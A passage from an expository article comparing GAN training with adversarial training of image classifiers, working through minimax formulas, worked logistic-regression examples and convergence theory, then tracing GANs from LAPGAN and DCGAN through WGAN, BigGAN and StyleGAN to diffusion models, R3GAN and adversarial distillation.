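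Szegedy and colleagues still went beyond the earlier security work by showing that invisible changes to an image could make AlexNet misclassify it. This was much stranger than a spammer rewriting a message until it got past a list of word scores, which surprised nobody. Goodfellow then added the linear explanation, FGSM and practical adversarial training.

### Did it take deep networks?

Both histories suggest that a game that already existed became influential once somebody made it work on deep networks. This fits GANs fairly well. Niemitalo had the game and roughly the right purpose in 2010, but he had no working system, and almost nobody noticed. Goodfellow had graphics processors, a well-tuned classifier to copy and software that computed the gradients. Even then, interest was moderate at first. He told Bauman that GANs took off in late 2015, after others had used them to make much better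 pictures.

Predictability minimization (PM) and artificial curiosity already used neural networks and backpropagation, but larger networks alone would not have turned them into GANs. A larger PM system would have produced better codes, and someone would still have had to use the contest between networks to generate data.

The story fits adversarial examples less well. Szegedy and colleagues posed an optimisation problem rather than a game, and Goodfellow offered the game as only one of several ways to understand adversarial training. The games that Dalvi and Globerson had formulated do not seem to have influenced either paper. Deep networks mattered here mainly as the target of the attacks. Biggio's group had fooled small neural networks months earlier, but that result drew far less attention than the same weakness in AlexNet, which had recently transformed image recognition.

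## Are the two kinds of adversarial training the same game?

Both of Goodfellow's ideas have been called "adversarial training". In 2014 he used the term for teaching a classifier to withstand altered images. In December 2016, at a NIPS workshop called "Adversarial Training", Goodfellow (2016) described in *Introduction to Generative Adversarial Networks* how a GAN seeks an equilibrium between two networks. Mathematically, both procedures are games in which one player tries to minimize a quantity and an opponent tries to maximize it. But the classifier's game is easier to play, because its opponent only has to find a harmful change to one image at a time, while a GAN's opponent is a second network that has to learn alongside the first.

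### The two formulas

GAN training aims to solve

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

and adversarial training of a classifier aims to solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

$\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights, $L$ for its loss, and $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of changes the adversary may make, such as all those that alter no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$. For each image $x$ with label $y$, the adversary finds the permitted change $\delta$ that raises the loss most. Training then adjusts the weights to minimize the average of these worst-case losses.

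*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the classifier formula standard and traced such formulas back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s. It describes FGSM as a one-step attempt at the inner maximisation and PGD as a many-step attempt. Two papers from 2015 had already applied a version of the formula to neural networks. Bing Xu co-wrote both the GAN paper and one of these 2015 papers, so at least one person besides Goodfellow worked on both games.

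| | GAN training | Adversarial training of a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Minimising player | generator | classifier |
| What it controls | its own weights | its own weights |
| Maximising player | discriminator | adversary |
| What it controls | one set of network weights, used for every input | a separate change to each input |
| What limits the maximising player | the size of its network and how long it trains | the perturbation budget |
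| What people keep | the generator | the classifier |
| What a perfect solution means | samples follow the data distribution and the discriminator outputs 0.5 | the worst-case loss is as low as this network can make it; if it is near zero, no permitted change works |

According to *A New Perspective on Stabilizing GANs training* (2020), the main difference is what the maximising player changes, which is an image in training on adversarial examples and the discriminator's weights in a GAN.

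The table pairs the generator with the classifier. The formulas support this pairing, as does the GAN paper's description of the generator as "pitted against an adversary", meaning the discriminator. People usually compare the generator to an attacker and the discriminator to the classifier under attack, as Goodfellow did when he recommended label smoothing. That comparison is based on the gradient, which runs back through a classifier to an image in both cases.

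Exchanging the min and the max in the GAN formula makes the discriminator choose first. It becomes something like a robust classifier, because it needs a rule that holds up against the worst possible fake. In the idealised game, where the discriminator can be any function, its best rule is to output 0.5 for everything, which gives the game the same value as in the original order, $-\log 4$. But every generator does equally well against this discriminator, so the game no longer favours generators whose samples resemble the data. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that when the players are the weights of neural networks, the two orders are not even guaranteed to have the same value.

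### A classifier game with an exact solution

For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, Goodfellow and colleagues derived the adversary's best move exactly. The classifier computes a score $w\cdot x+b$ and passes it through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. The labels are $y=1$ and $y=-1$, so the margin, $y(w\cdot x+b)$, is positive when the answer is right. The ordinary loss is $\zeta(-\text{margin})$, where $\zeta(z)=\log(1+e^z)$ is the softplus function.

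As with the single linear unit, the worst change shifts the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, written $\|w\|_1$. The margin falls by that amount, so the worst-case loss is

$$\max_{\delta} L = \zeta\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w\cdot x+b)\big)$$

Let the weights be $(2,-1)$ with $b=0$, the input $(1, 0.5)$, the label 1 and the budget 0.25. The margin is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the loss is 0.201. The adversary lowers the first value to 0.75 and raises the second to 0.75. Since $\|w\|_1$ is 3, the margin falls by 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, to 0.75, and the loss rises to 0.387. No other change within the budget raises the loss as much, so FGSM solves the inner problem exactly. On handwritten 3s and 7s, the same attack raised a logistic classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

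The 2014 paper misprints this formula as $\zeta(y(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - w\cdot x - b))$, where $y$ also multiplies the norm. This is correct only for $y=1$. For an input with label −1 and a score of −1.5, the correct worst-case loss is again 0.387, but the printed formula gives 0.100, as if the adversary had lowered the loss.

The exact formula also shows how adversarial training differs from L1 weight decay, an older technique that adds a multiple of $\|w\|_1$ to the loss. With a multiplier of 0.25, weight decay would add 0.75 to the loss in this example, however well the classifier performed. In adversarial training, the same 0.75 is inside the softplus, so its effect on the loss shrinks as the margin grows. At a margin of 10, the adversary can raise the loss by only about 0.00005.

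Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the effect may not fade, because a model too simple for its task may never reach such margins, and adversarial training then makes its fit worse. They also tried adversarial training and weight decay on maxout networks for MNIST. Adversarial training worked well with a budget of 0.25, but weight decay on the first layer was too strong even with a multiplier of 0.0025, leaving the network with more than 5% error on its training data.

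### Why the players can circle

GAN training usually updates each network by a small gradient step, without waiting for the other to finish. In his 2016 tutorial, Goodfellow used a very small game to show what can go wrong. One player controls a number $x$ and wants $xy$ to be small, and the other controls $y$ and wants $xy$ to be large. The equilibrium is at $x=y=0$. If both take gradient steps of size $\eta$ at the same moment, the new values are

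$$x' = x-\eta y, \qquad y' = y+\eta x$$

and the squared distance from the equilibrium becomes

$$x'^2+y'^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2)$$

The cross terms cancel, so the distance always grows. Each player's step is correct for the opponent's current position, but the opponent moves at the same time. With steps of size 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1% per step. After 100 steps, the players are $1.01^{50}$, or about 1.64, times as far from the equilibrium as at the start and have circled it about one and a half times.

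Smaller steps slow the outward drift, and with infinitely small steps the players would circle the equilibrium forever at the same distance. Taking turns, as in the 2014 GAN algorithm, also keeps that distance roughly constant, but the players still never reach the equilibrium.

A real GAN is far more complicated than this, and Goodfellow wrote that no theory predicted whether its training would converge. But he compared the way GANs jump from mode to mode to this circling. In *Controlled-Minimax* (2026), ordinary training of a toy GAN got stuck in a cycle.

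The circling stops if $y$ must lie between −1 and 1 and the second player picks the best $y$ in that range before every step of $x$. The best $y$ is 1 when $x$ is positive and −1 when $x$ is negative, so the first player is now minimizing $|x|$. Starting from 1 with steps of 0.1, $x$ reaches zero in ten steps and then stays within 0.1 of it.

Adversarial training of a classifier works much like this version. The adversary starts afresh on each image, so it has no earlier solution to correct. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that the maximisation separates by input, since changing one image does not affect the loss on another. The adversary therefore solves many small problems instead of one large one. Mądry and colleagues used 40 PGD steps for an MNIST digit and 7 for a CIFAR-10 picture. According to Goodfellow, training a GAN's discriminator to its optimum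 takes tens of thousands of steps, and the result is out of date as soon as the generator changes.

In *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019), Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan proved a general version. If the second player's reply is always within a fixed error of the best possible one, gradient descent for the first player settles near a point where the worst-case loss is almost flat, whereas simultaneous steps can cycle. Part of the remaining slope depends on that fixed error and does not shrink with more training. The proof assumes a smooth loss and a reply close to the best one anywhere within the budget. An attack on a deep network can only search for a good reply, so the guarantee does not fully cover adversarial training in practice either.

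### When can a player ignore its opponent's reaction?

After the adversary has altered an image, training treats the altered image as fixed and takes an ordinary gradient step on the weights. This seems short-sighted, because the adversary will respond to the new weights with a different change. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, explains why the shortcut can still be right. Write the worst-case loss for one image as

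$$\phi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

If the loss is smooth in the weights and a single change $\delta^*$ attains the maximum, then

$$\nabla\phi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\,x+\delta^*,\,y)$$

Because the adversary is already at its optimum, a slight adjustment gains it almost nothing, so the learner can ignore that adjustment when computing its gradient.

The logistic example confirms this. With the altered input fixed at (0.75, 0.75), the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is (−0.241, −0.241). Differentiating the exact worst-case formula, which includes the adversary's reaction, gives the same gradient.

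The convergence proof in the GAN paper relies on a closely related fact about the maximum of a family of convex functions. This fact justifies updating the generator against an optimal discriminator as if the discriminator were fixed. The argument works in the idealised GAN because each generator has only one optimal discriminator, at least wherever data or samples occur.

Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that the theorem's conditions fail for deep classifiers. ReLU networks have corners where the loss is not smooth, and PGD finds local maxima that may not be the highest. They argued that training almost never lands exactly on a corner. They also said that one can apply the theorem to a smaller set of changes within which the local maximum is the highest, so the training step still makes progress against that attack.

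They also claimed that the gradient at any maximiser gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls, even when several changes are equally harmful. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) disproved this with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. The original proof shows that stepping along the gradient raises the worst-case loss and concludes that stepping the opposite way lowers it. That doesn't follow when several adversarial examples are tied, because a step that lowers the loss on one can raise it on another.

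Ties can cause trouble even in logistic regression. Let the weights be (2, 0), the input (0.3, 0.1) and the label 1, and let the adversary change each input value by at most 0.25. The score is 0.6, and the adversary can cut it to 0.1 by lowering the first value to 0.05. The second value has a weight of zero, so every allowed change to it is equally good for the adversary. Suppose the adversary raises it to 0.35.

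A training step now adds a multiple of the altered input, (0.05, 0.35), to the weights. Adding all of it gives weights of (2.05, 0.35) and raises the unaltered input's score to 0.65. But the second weight is no longer zero, so the adversary can exploit it too. The adversary can now cut the score by 0.25 × 2.4 = 0.6, to 0.05, which raises the worst-case loss from 0.644 to 0.668. Any step in this direction raises that loss, though a smaller step raises it less.

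Latorre and colleagues proposed combining several worst-case examples before taking a step. In the logistic case, the adversary's extreme choices for the second value are 0.35 and −0.15. Weighted 30% and 70%, they average to zero, so the step changes only the first weight. The worst-case score then rises from 0.1 to 0.1025. There can be infinitely many worst-case examples, as there are here, so *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a practical version that uses a finite set.

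On CIFAR-10, the combined direction made networks robust faster early in training. But ordinary PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the values inside a network. Latorre and colleagues said that current theory could not explain this. The error in the proof seems to have done little harm in practice.

Danskin's theorem is also relevant to a remark in the 2014 paper, where Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that training a network on FGSM examples cannot account for how the adversary will react to a change in the network's weights, because the sign function is flat. If the first weight in the logistic example grows from 2 to 2.1, its sign stays the same, so the attack does too.

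They also tried attacks that change smoothly with the network's weights, such as adding a multiple of the gradient itself. If an attack on the logistic classifier subtracts 0.1 times the weights from the input, it lowers the score by $0.1(w_1^2+w_2^2)$, which is 0.5 for the weights (2, −1). As the first weight grows, this drop grows at a rate of 0.4, but a learner that treats the altered input as fixed calculates a rate of only 0.2. Training on these smoother attacks let the network account for how the attack would react to its weights, but improved ordinary accuracy much less than training on FGSM did. The group suggested that the smoother attacks were perhaps too easy to resist.

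For a linear classifier, FGSM finds the perturbation that maximizes the loss, so by Danskin's theorem the learner can ignore how the perturbation changes with the weights and still compute the correct gradient, unless a weight is exactly zero. In a deep network, FGSM may miss the maximum. Training can then lower the loss at the FGSM point while leaving the network vulnerable to other perturbations within the budget, and the gradient used in training doesn't reflect that vulnerability.

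Anticipating the opponent's reaction helps GANs more, because the discriminator is usually still far from its best reply. In the game $xy$, suppose the first player allows for one step of its opponent's reply by minimising $x(y+0.1x)$ instead of $xy$. With the same steps of 0.1, the distance from the equilibrium now shrinks to roughly 0.6 times its starting value in 100 steps, instead of growing to 1.64 times. "Unrolled" GANs, which Goodfellow discussed in his tutorial, apply the same idea over several discriminator steps.

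### One theory for both games

Goodfellow's workshop abstract describes GAN training as the search for a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. Jin and colleagues argued that this is the wrong goal for both GANs and adversarial training, because both are sequential games. The first player picks a generator or a classifier, and the second player sees that choice before picking a discriminator or a perturbation.

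Their example $\sin(x+y)$ shows how much the order of moves can matter. If $y$ moves second, it can always raise the value to 1, and if $x$ moves second, it can always lower the value to −1. No Nash equilibrium exists, since at any position at least one player could do better by moving.

Jin and colleagues proposed the local minimax point as a better goal. At such a point, the second player cannot improve with a small move, and the first player cannot improve with a small move if the second can make a small reply. The function $-x^2+5xy-y^2$ has one at (0, 0). If $y$ stayed at 0, the first player could lower the value by moving $x$ either way. But the second player can reply by setting $y$ to $2.5x$, which raises the value to $5.25x^2$, so the first player does better by keeping $x$ at 0.

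With very small steps, players of equal speed circle this point forever. If the second player moves faster than the first, they spiral into it. The group proved more generally that, as the second player's speed advantage grows without limit, the points where gradient steps can stably settle are exactly the local minimax points, apart from some degenerate cases.

*Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (2020) interprets a local minimax point as the first player "doing infinitesimal robust optimization". This description fits both a classifier preparing for small attacks and a generator facing small changes in its discriminator. Jiang and Chen (2022), in *Optimality conditions for nonsmooth nonconvex-nonconcave min-max problems and generative adversarial networks*, extended the conditions for such points to games with constraints and functions that are not smooth, and used GANs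 as an illustration. But local minimax points do not always exist, and in some games even the best overall solution is not one.

Finding a solution can also be very hard. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) called the difficulty of the general problem "wide open". *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) then settled the main question by proving that finding even a local solution is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of problems that includes computing Nash equilibria, and computer scientists expect that no fast method solves all of them.

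The 2026 result covers games in which each player has separate limits, as in GANs and adversarial training. An earlier proof covered only games in which one player's move limits what the other may do. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues proved hardness even for sums of simple terms like $xy$, if there are enough variables, in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (2026). *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) proves hardness in only two dimensions, but for a smaller class of problems called CLS.

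These worst-case results rule out a fast method that works for every such game, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved quickly. They do not imply that any particular GAN or classifier is hard to train.

Researchers therefore look for problems with special structure. Gao and Liu (2026), in *An Efficient Stochastic First-Order Algorithm for Nonconvex–Strongly Concave Minimax Optimization*, list GANs and adversarial training as applications of minimax optimisation. Their guarantee holds only if the second player's problem has a single, well-rounded peak, which is generally not true of training a deep discriminator or attacking a deep classifier. They tested their method on a different robust optimisation problem.

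*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) takes a more promising approach. It studies games that are well behaved in terms of the functions the networks compute, even though they are badly behaved in terms of the networks' weights. The idealised GAN is such a game, which is why the 2014 proof works. The paper also lists generating adversarial examples against a fixed classifier as an example, but only under suitable conditions on the networks and the loss.

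### A shared idea or a shared word?

The best reason to think the two games share an idea is that a formula can replace a perfect second player in both. The generator then minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, plus a constant, while the logistic classifier minimises $\zeta(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w\cdot x+b))$. In practice, neither the divergence between two sets of photographs nor a deep network's exact worst-case loss is known, so training uses an opponent to estimate them. The learner then treats the opponent's answer as fixed when it updates, and the same kind of theorem gives the conditions under which this is valid.

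Researchers have also moved away from a strict minimax game in both kinds of training. In GANs, they did so with the $\log D$ loss. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argued for a similar change to classifier training in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. An attacker wants a wrong answer, and a high loss doesn't guarantee one. Suppose one change to an image gives the right label a probability of 0.3 and each of the other nine labels less than 0.1. The classifier still answers correctly, even though the loss is 1.20. Another change gives the right label 0.45 and one wrong label 0.5, which makes the answer wrong with a loss of only 0.80. An adversary that maximises the loss would choose the first change and fail to cause an error.

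However, the minimax form is too common to show a special relationship. Wald used it decades before either kind of adversarial training existed, and predictability minimization uses it too. *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) finds an "adversarial idea" in GANs, adversarial examples and the Go-playing program AlphaGo, but adds that adversarial networks and adversarial examples have different objectives. The difference in what the second player controls also has large practical effects. Circling is a central problem for GANs but a minor one for classifiers, because their adversary starts again with every image.

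GANs and adversarial training are therefore games of the same general kind, but a method that improves one will not necessarily help the other. Goodfellow's distinction between contrived and real conflicts also matters, because flaws in training are easier to miss when the conflict is real. A classifier trained against too weak an adversary can pass every test during training and still fail against a real attacker, whereas if a GAN's discriminator gives poor feedback, the flaws are usually visible in the generator's images.

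## What became of generative adversarial networks after 2014?

The first GANs made convincing handwritten digits but poor photographs. Over the next few years, researchers learned to train much larger GANs, which produced more realistic images than any other method. Around 2021 diffusion models overtook them, mainly because diffusion models are easier to train and capture more of the variety in the training data. GANs have since become somewhat more competitive, and many fast image and video generators still use a discriminator for part of their training.

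### Making the pictures convincing

*Deep Generative Image Models using a Laplacian Pyramid of Adversarial Networks* (Denton, Chintala and colleagues, 2015) introduced LAPGAN, which splits image generation between several GANs. The first generates an image of 8 by 8 pixels. A second generator receives an enlarged, blurry version of this image along with fresh noise, and produces the missing detail. For CIFAR-10, the image grows in this way from 8 to 14 to 28 pixels across. Each generator has its own discriminator, which receives the same blurry image and classifies the added detail as real or generated.

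Fifteen volunteers made about 10,000 judgements of images shown for between 0.05 and 2 seconds. They took LAPGAN's images for real about 40% of the time, compared with 10% for an ordinary GAN. But no discriminator compared the output of the whole chain with a real picture, and errors built up from one stage to the next. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) complained that the objects in LAPGAN's images looked "wobbly".

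Radford and colleagues went back to a single generator and searched for a network design that would train reliably. Their design, DCGAN, uses convolutions throughout, including to enlarge and shrink the image, and has no fully connected hidden layers. Batch normalisation was critical because without it deep generators tended to produce the same image for every input. Applying it to every layer made training oscillate, so they left it out of the generator's last layer and the discriminator's first.

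DCGAN learned to generate 64-by-64-pixel images of bedrooms from about three million photographs. The generator's random input also had a useful structure. Radford and colleagues averaged the inputs behind three pictures of men with glasses, subtracted the average for men without glasses, and added the average for women without glasses. The generator produced a picture of a woman with glasses from the result.

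Goodfellow told Bauman that LAPGAN convinced him GANs were promising, and that interest in them grew rapidly with DCGAN. But DCGAN was a list of settings that happened to work and did not explain why other designs failed.

### Limiting how sharply the discriminator can change

Arjovsky and Bottou attributed the generator's vanishing gradient to the lack of overlap between real and generated images, and first proposed adding random noise to both. *A Brief Introduction to Generative Models* (2021) explains that enough noise makes the two distributions overlap, so the discriminator can again give the generator a usable gradient.

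In *Wasserstein GAN*, Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) replaced the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is a pile of sand, this distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand times how far it moves. In the earlier example, with all the data at 0 and all the samples at $t$, the distance is $|t|$, which, unlike the divergence, shrinks steadily as the samples approach the data.

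Nobody can compute the distance directly for photographs, but a classic theorem turns it into a problem for a network:

$$W = \max_{f}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}[f(x)]$$

The maximum is over all functions $f$ whose slope never exceeds 1 in size. A network that estimates $f$ replaces the discriminator, and Arjovsky and colleagues called it a critic because it gives a score instead of a probability. In the example with $t$ above zero, Zhao gives the best critic as $f(x)=-x$. It scores the data 0 and the samples $-t$, a difference of $t$. Its slope has size 1 everywhere, so the generator receives an equally strong signal however far its samples are from the data. Without the slope limit, $f$ could be $-1000x$ or steeper, and the maximum would be infinite.

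Arjovsky and colleagues trained the critic for five steps for each generator step. They argued that, ideally, researchers should train the critic to its optimum, which in an ordinary GAN would make the generator's gradient vanish. They also found that the critic's loss fell as the pictures improved, so researchers could finally use the loss to track progress. Their claim that a fully trained critic makes mode collapse impossible was too strong in practice. Zhao notes that the method does not remove mode collapse, make the problem convex, or guarantee that a neural critic finds the best function.

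Arjovsky and colleagues limited the slope by clipping every weight of the critic to between −0.01 and 0.01, which they called "a clearly terrible way" to do it. Suppose each layer has 100 units and every weight is at the upper limit. Each unit adds up 100 inputs times 0.01, so a signal passes through unchanged. A limit of 0.1 would multiply the signal by 10 at every layer, making it a trillion times larger after 12 layers, while a limit of 0.001 would make it a trillion times smaller. In *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) tried these three limits on 12-layer critics, and in every case the gradient grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer. Clipped critics also learned functions that were far too simple.

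Gulrajani and colleagues added a penalty to the critic's loss instead:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\Big[\big(\|\nabla_{\hat x} D(\hat x)\|_2 - 1\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the critic, $\lambda$ is 10, and $\hat x$ is a random point on the line between a real image and a generated one. The gradient is taken with respect to the input, as in FGSM attacks on classifiers. The penalty is zero where the critic's slope is 1.

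They tested the gradient penalty on 200 randomly chosen network designs, trained on small ImageNet pictures. A design succeeded if it reached an Inception score of 5. This score uses a trained classifier and is high when each image clearly belongs to one class and the images cover many classes. Of the 200 designs, 147 succeeded only with the gradient penalty, 42 succeeded with either the penalty or ordinary GAN training, and 11 failed with both. None succeeded only with ordinary training. For the same network design, though, the two methods gave pictures of similar quality, and training with the penalty took longer than training DCGAN on CIFAR-10. The penalty's benefit was more reliable training, which let researchers try deeper networks, including one with 101 layers.

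The penalty applies to the slope only at the sampled points. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) limits the slope everywhere by dividing each layer's weight matrix $W$ by its spectral norm $\sigma(W)$, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen an input. Then no layer can enlarge the difference between two inputs, and neither can the whole discriminator, provided that the activation functions between its layers have slopes of at most 1. Szegedy and colleagues had calculated the same kind of bound for AlexNet and found it far above 1.

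### Larger and better pictures

A convolutional filter covers only a small patch at a time, so distant parts of a generated picture may not fit together. Zhang, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Attention Generative Adversarial Networks*, added layers in which each location can draw on features from every other location. The discriminator can then check whether distant details are consistent. They also applied spectral normalisation to the generator, which improved training.

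The main measure from this period on is the Fréchet Inception distance, or FID. To calculate it, researchers pass real and generated images through a trained classifier and compare the mean and spread of its internal features. A lower FID is better, and identical statistics give zero. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues reduced the best published FID from 27.62 to 18.65.

BigGAN, by Andrew Brock, Jeff Donahue and Karen Simonyan, followed later in 2018 and used far larger networks. Its deeper version scored 6.02 on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels. BigGAN also introduced the truncation trick, which makes the pictures more realistic but less varied by discarding extreme values of the generator's random input.

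StyleGAN, released by Nvidia researchers around the same time, was best known for generating faces. Its generator converts the random input into a "style" that adjusts every layer of the network, and adds separate noise for fine detail. In 2019 Philip Wang used StyleGAN for the website This Person Does Not Exist. The next version, StyleGAN2, reached an FID of 3.78 on 256-by-256-pixel images from FFHQ, a set of face photographs.

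### Why diffusion models overtook GANs

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training takes a real image $x_0$, adds a random amount of noise $\epsilon$ to make $x_t$, and asks a network to predict the noise from the result:

$$\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon\|^2$$

To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, improved the network and compared it with the best GANs. On ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels they found:

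| Model | Steps per image | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep | 1 | 6.95 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| Diffusion | 250 | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Diffusion with guidance | 250 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Diffusion with guidance | 25 | 5.44 | 0.81 | 0.49 |

Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of the real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of the generated ones. BigGAN-deep's recall was low, missing almost three quarters of the real images. The diffusion model produced single flamingos and a tench with nobody holding it, neither of which appeared in the GAN's samples.

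Without guidance, the diffusion model had a worse FID than BigGAN-deep at this size. Guidance uses a classifier trained on noisy images. At every step, the program computes how to change the image to raise the probability of the wanted class, and shifts the image that way. This is the same input gradient used to make adversarial examples, and at first it had a similar effect. The classifier gave the wanted class a probability of about 50%, but the pictures did not look like that class. Making the gradient up to ten times larger produced recognisable pictures. Like truncation, guidance gives up some variety for realism, so part of the diffusion model's advantage came from a trade that GANs already made. Even so, its recall was nearly twice that of BigGAN-deep.

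Diffusion also beat StyleGAN2 without guidance, with an FID of 2.57 against 3.84 on photographs of horses and 5.57 against 7.25 on cats.

Dhariwal and Nichol stressed that diffusion models have a stationary training objective. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise added to an image, and the correct answer for a given noisy image stays the same throughout training. A GAN's generator learns from a discriminator that changes after every round, so the two networks can oscillate or become unbalanced. The diffusion objective also encourages better coverage of the training data, because the model repeatedly has to reconstruct every training image. A GAN's generator never has to reproduce any particular image, so it can do well for a long time while leaving some out.

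Goodfellow gave Bauman much the same explanation in November 2025. He said that GANs are no longer the best generative models largely because training one network requires training a second in its inner loop. His friends had raised this objection at the party in 2014, and he now called it fair. In his view, GANs got image generation moving when nobody knew a good alternative, and simpler methods later replaced them. He added that GANs played little part in generating pictures from text prompts, though Bauman pointed out that the artists Ryan Murdock and Katherine Crowson built the first openly available text-to-image systems by combining GANs with other models.

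NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) gave the GAN paper its Test of Time award in December 2024, about three years after diffusion had become the leading method. David Warde-Farley gave the talk for the group. According to Goodfellow, the talk emphasised that all the co-authors had made important contributions and that others in their lab had helped too. One colleague, Frédéric Bastien, had rushed to finish a feature of the lab's software that the paper needed.

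### A simpler GAN

The same conference accepted *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025), which argued that GANs had fallen behind partly because their designs were out of date. Huang and colleagues noted that StyleGAN still resembled DCGAN apart from a collection of poorly understood tricks. They wanted a loss stable enough to make those tricks unnecessary, and called the resulting model R3GAN.

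Their relativistic loss, an idea Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau proposed in 2018, scores each generated image relative to a real one. If the discriminator gives a real image a raw score of 3 and a generated one a score of 1, an ordinary discriminator turns the 1 into a 73% probability of being real, and the generator's $\log D$ loss is 0.31. The relativistic loss uses the difference, −2, which corresponds to a probability of 12% and a loss of 2.13. An ordinary loss favours mode collapse because the generator can push all its samples just past a single boundary and stop, but comparing pairs removes that boundary.

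The relativistic loss alone does not always converge, so Huang and colleagues added two older penalties:

$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2, \qquad R_2 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2$$

Both penalties push the discriminator's slope toward 0, whereas Gulrajani's pushes it toward 1. A slope of 1 is useful while the generated samples are far from the data, but it keeps pushing them after they get there. Huang and colleagues proved that training with their loss converges if it starts close enough to the solution. That is a weak guarantee for a network that starts from random weights, so they also tested the loss on a set of images with 1,000 modes. Training failed with only $R_1$. With both penalties, the generator produced images from 693 modes when trained with the ordinary GAN loss and from all 1,000 when trained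 with the relativistic loss.

They then took StyleGAN2 apart and rebuilt it, scoring each version on FFHQ at 256 by 256 pixels after a fairly short training run:

| Version | FID |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
| Stripped of ten special features | 12.46 |
| With the new loss | 11.65 |
| With a modern residual design | 9.95 |
| With wider, grouped convolutions | 7.05 |

The new loss accounts for only about 15% of the improvement over the stripped version, and the newer network design accounts for the rest. Huang and colleagues would reply that the stable loss allowed them to change the design.

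With full training, R3GAN scored 2.75 on these faces, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2 and 4.98 for a diffusion model that takes 200 steps. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, it scored 2.09. The R3GAN paper lists Dhariwal and Nichol's 2021 diffusion model at 2.91, but that figure is for deterministic sampling, and they had reported 2.07 for their best version. R3GAN therefore roughly matched that model, but in one step instead of 250. Its recall was 0.59, slightly below the 0.63 of many diffusion models and well above BigGAN-deep's 0.48.

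Huang and colleagues did not test R3GAN on larger ImageNet images or on text prompts. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) uses it to generate images of embryos, for which data is scarce.

### Discriminators for fast diffusion models

Diffusion models need many steps per image, so researchers train faster "student" models to do the same work in one step or a few. If a student is trained to match the slow model's output pixel by pixel, its pictures look slightly blurred, because squared error is lowest when the student averages over details it cannot reproduce. Suppose a pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1) and the student cannot predict which. A guess of 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.25, while either definite guess has 0.5, so the student outputs grey. A discriminator can easily learn that real pictures do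 not have grey there, so its loss trains the student to output black or white instead.

*Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that many of the best few-step generators still depend on adversarial training for their final refinement. An early example is adversarial diffusion distillation, which Axel Sauer and colleagues at Stability AI developed in 2023. It trains a fast student model using both a discriminator's loss and guidance from a slower diffusion model.

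In January 2025 a ByteDance group that included Shanchuan Lin applied the idea to video and called it adversarial post-training. They took a trained video diffusion model and trained it further as a GAN's generator, using real data as the standard instead of a slower model's output. Their system generated two seconds of high-definition video in a single pass. The exact $R_1$ penalty takes a lot of computation for such large networks, so they used an approximation that penalises the discriminator when adding slight random noise to an input changes its output.

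Discriminators bring back some of the old difficulties of GANs. *Self-Adversarial One Step Generation via Condition Shifting* (2026) reports that they make one-step images more realistic but often cause instability and require extra computation. *TwinFlow* (2025) finds that few-step methods struggle to produce good images in one step without a GAN loss, and proposes that the model supply its own adversarial signal instead.

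### Adversarial flow models

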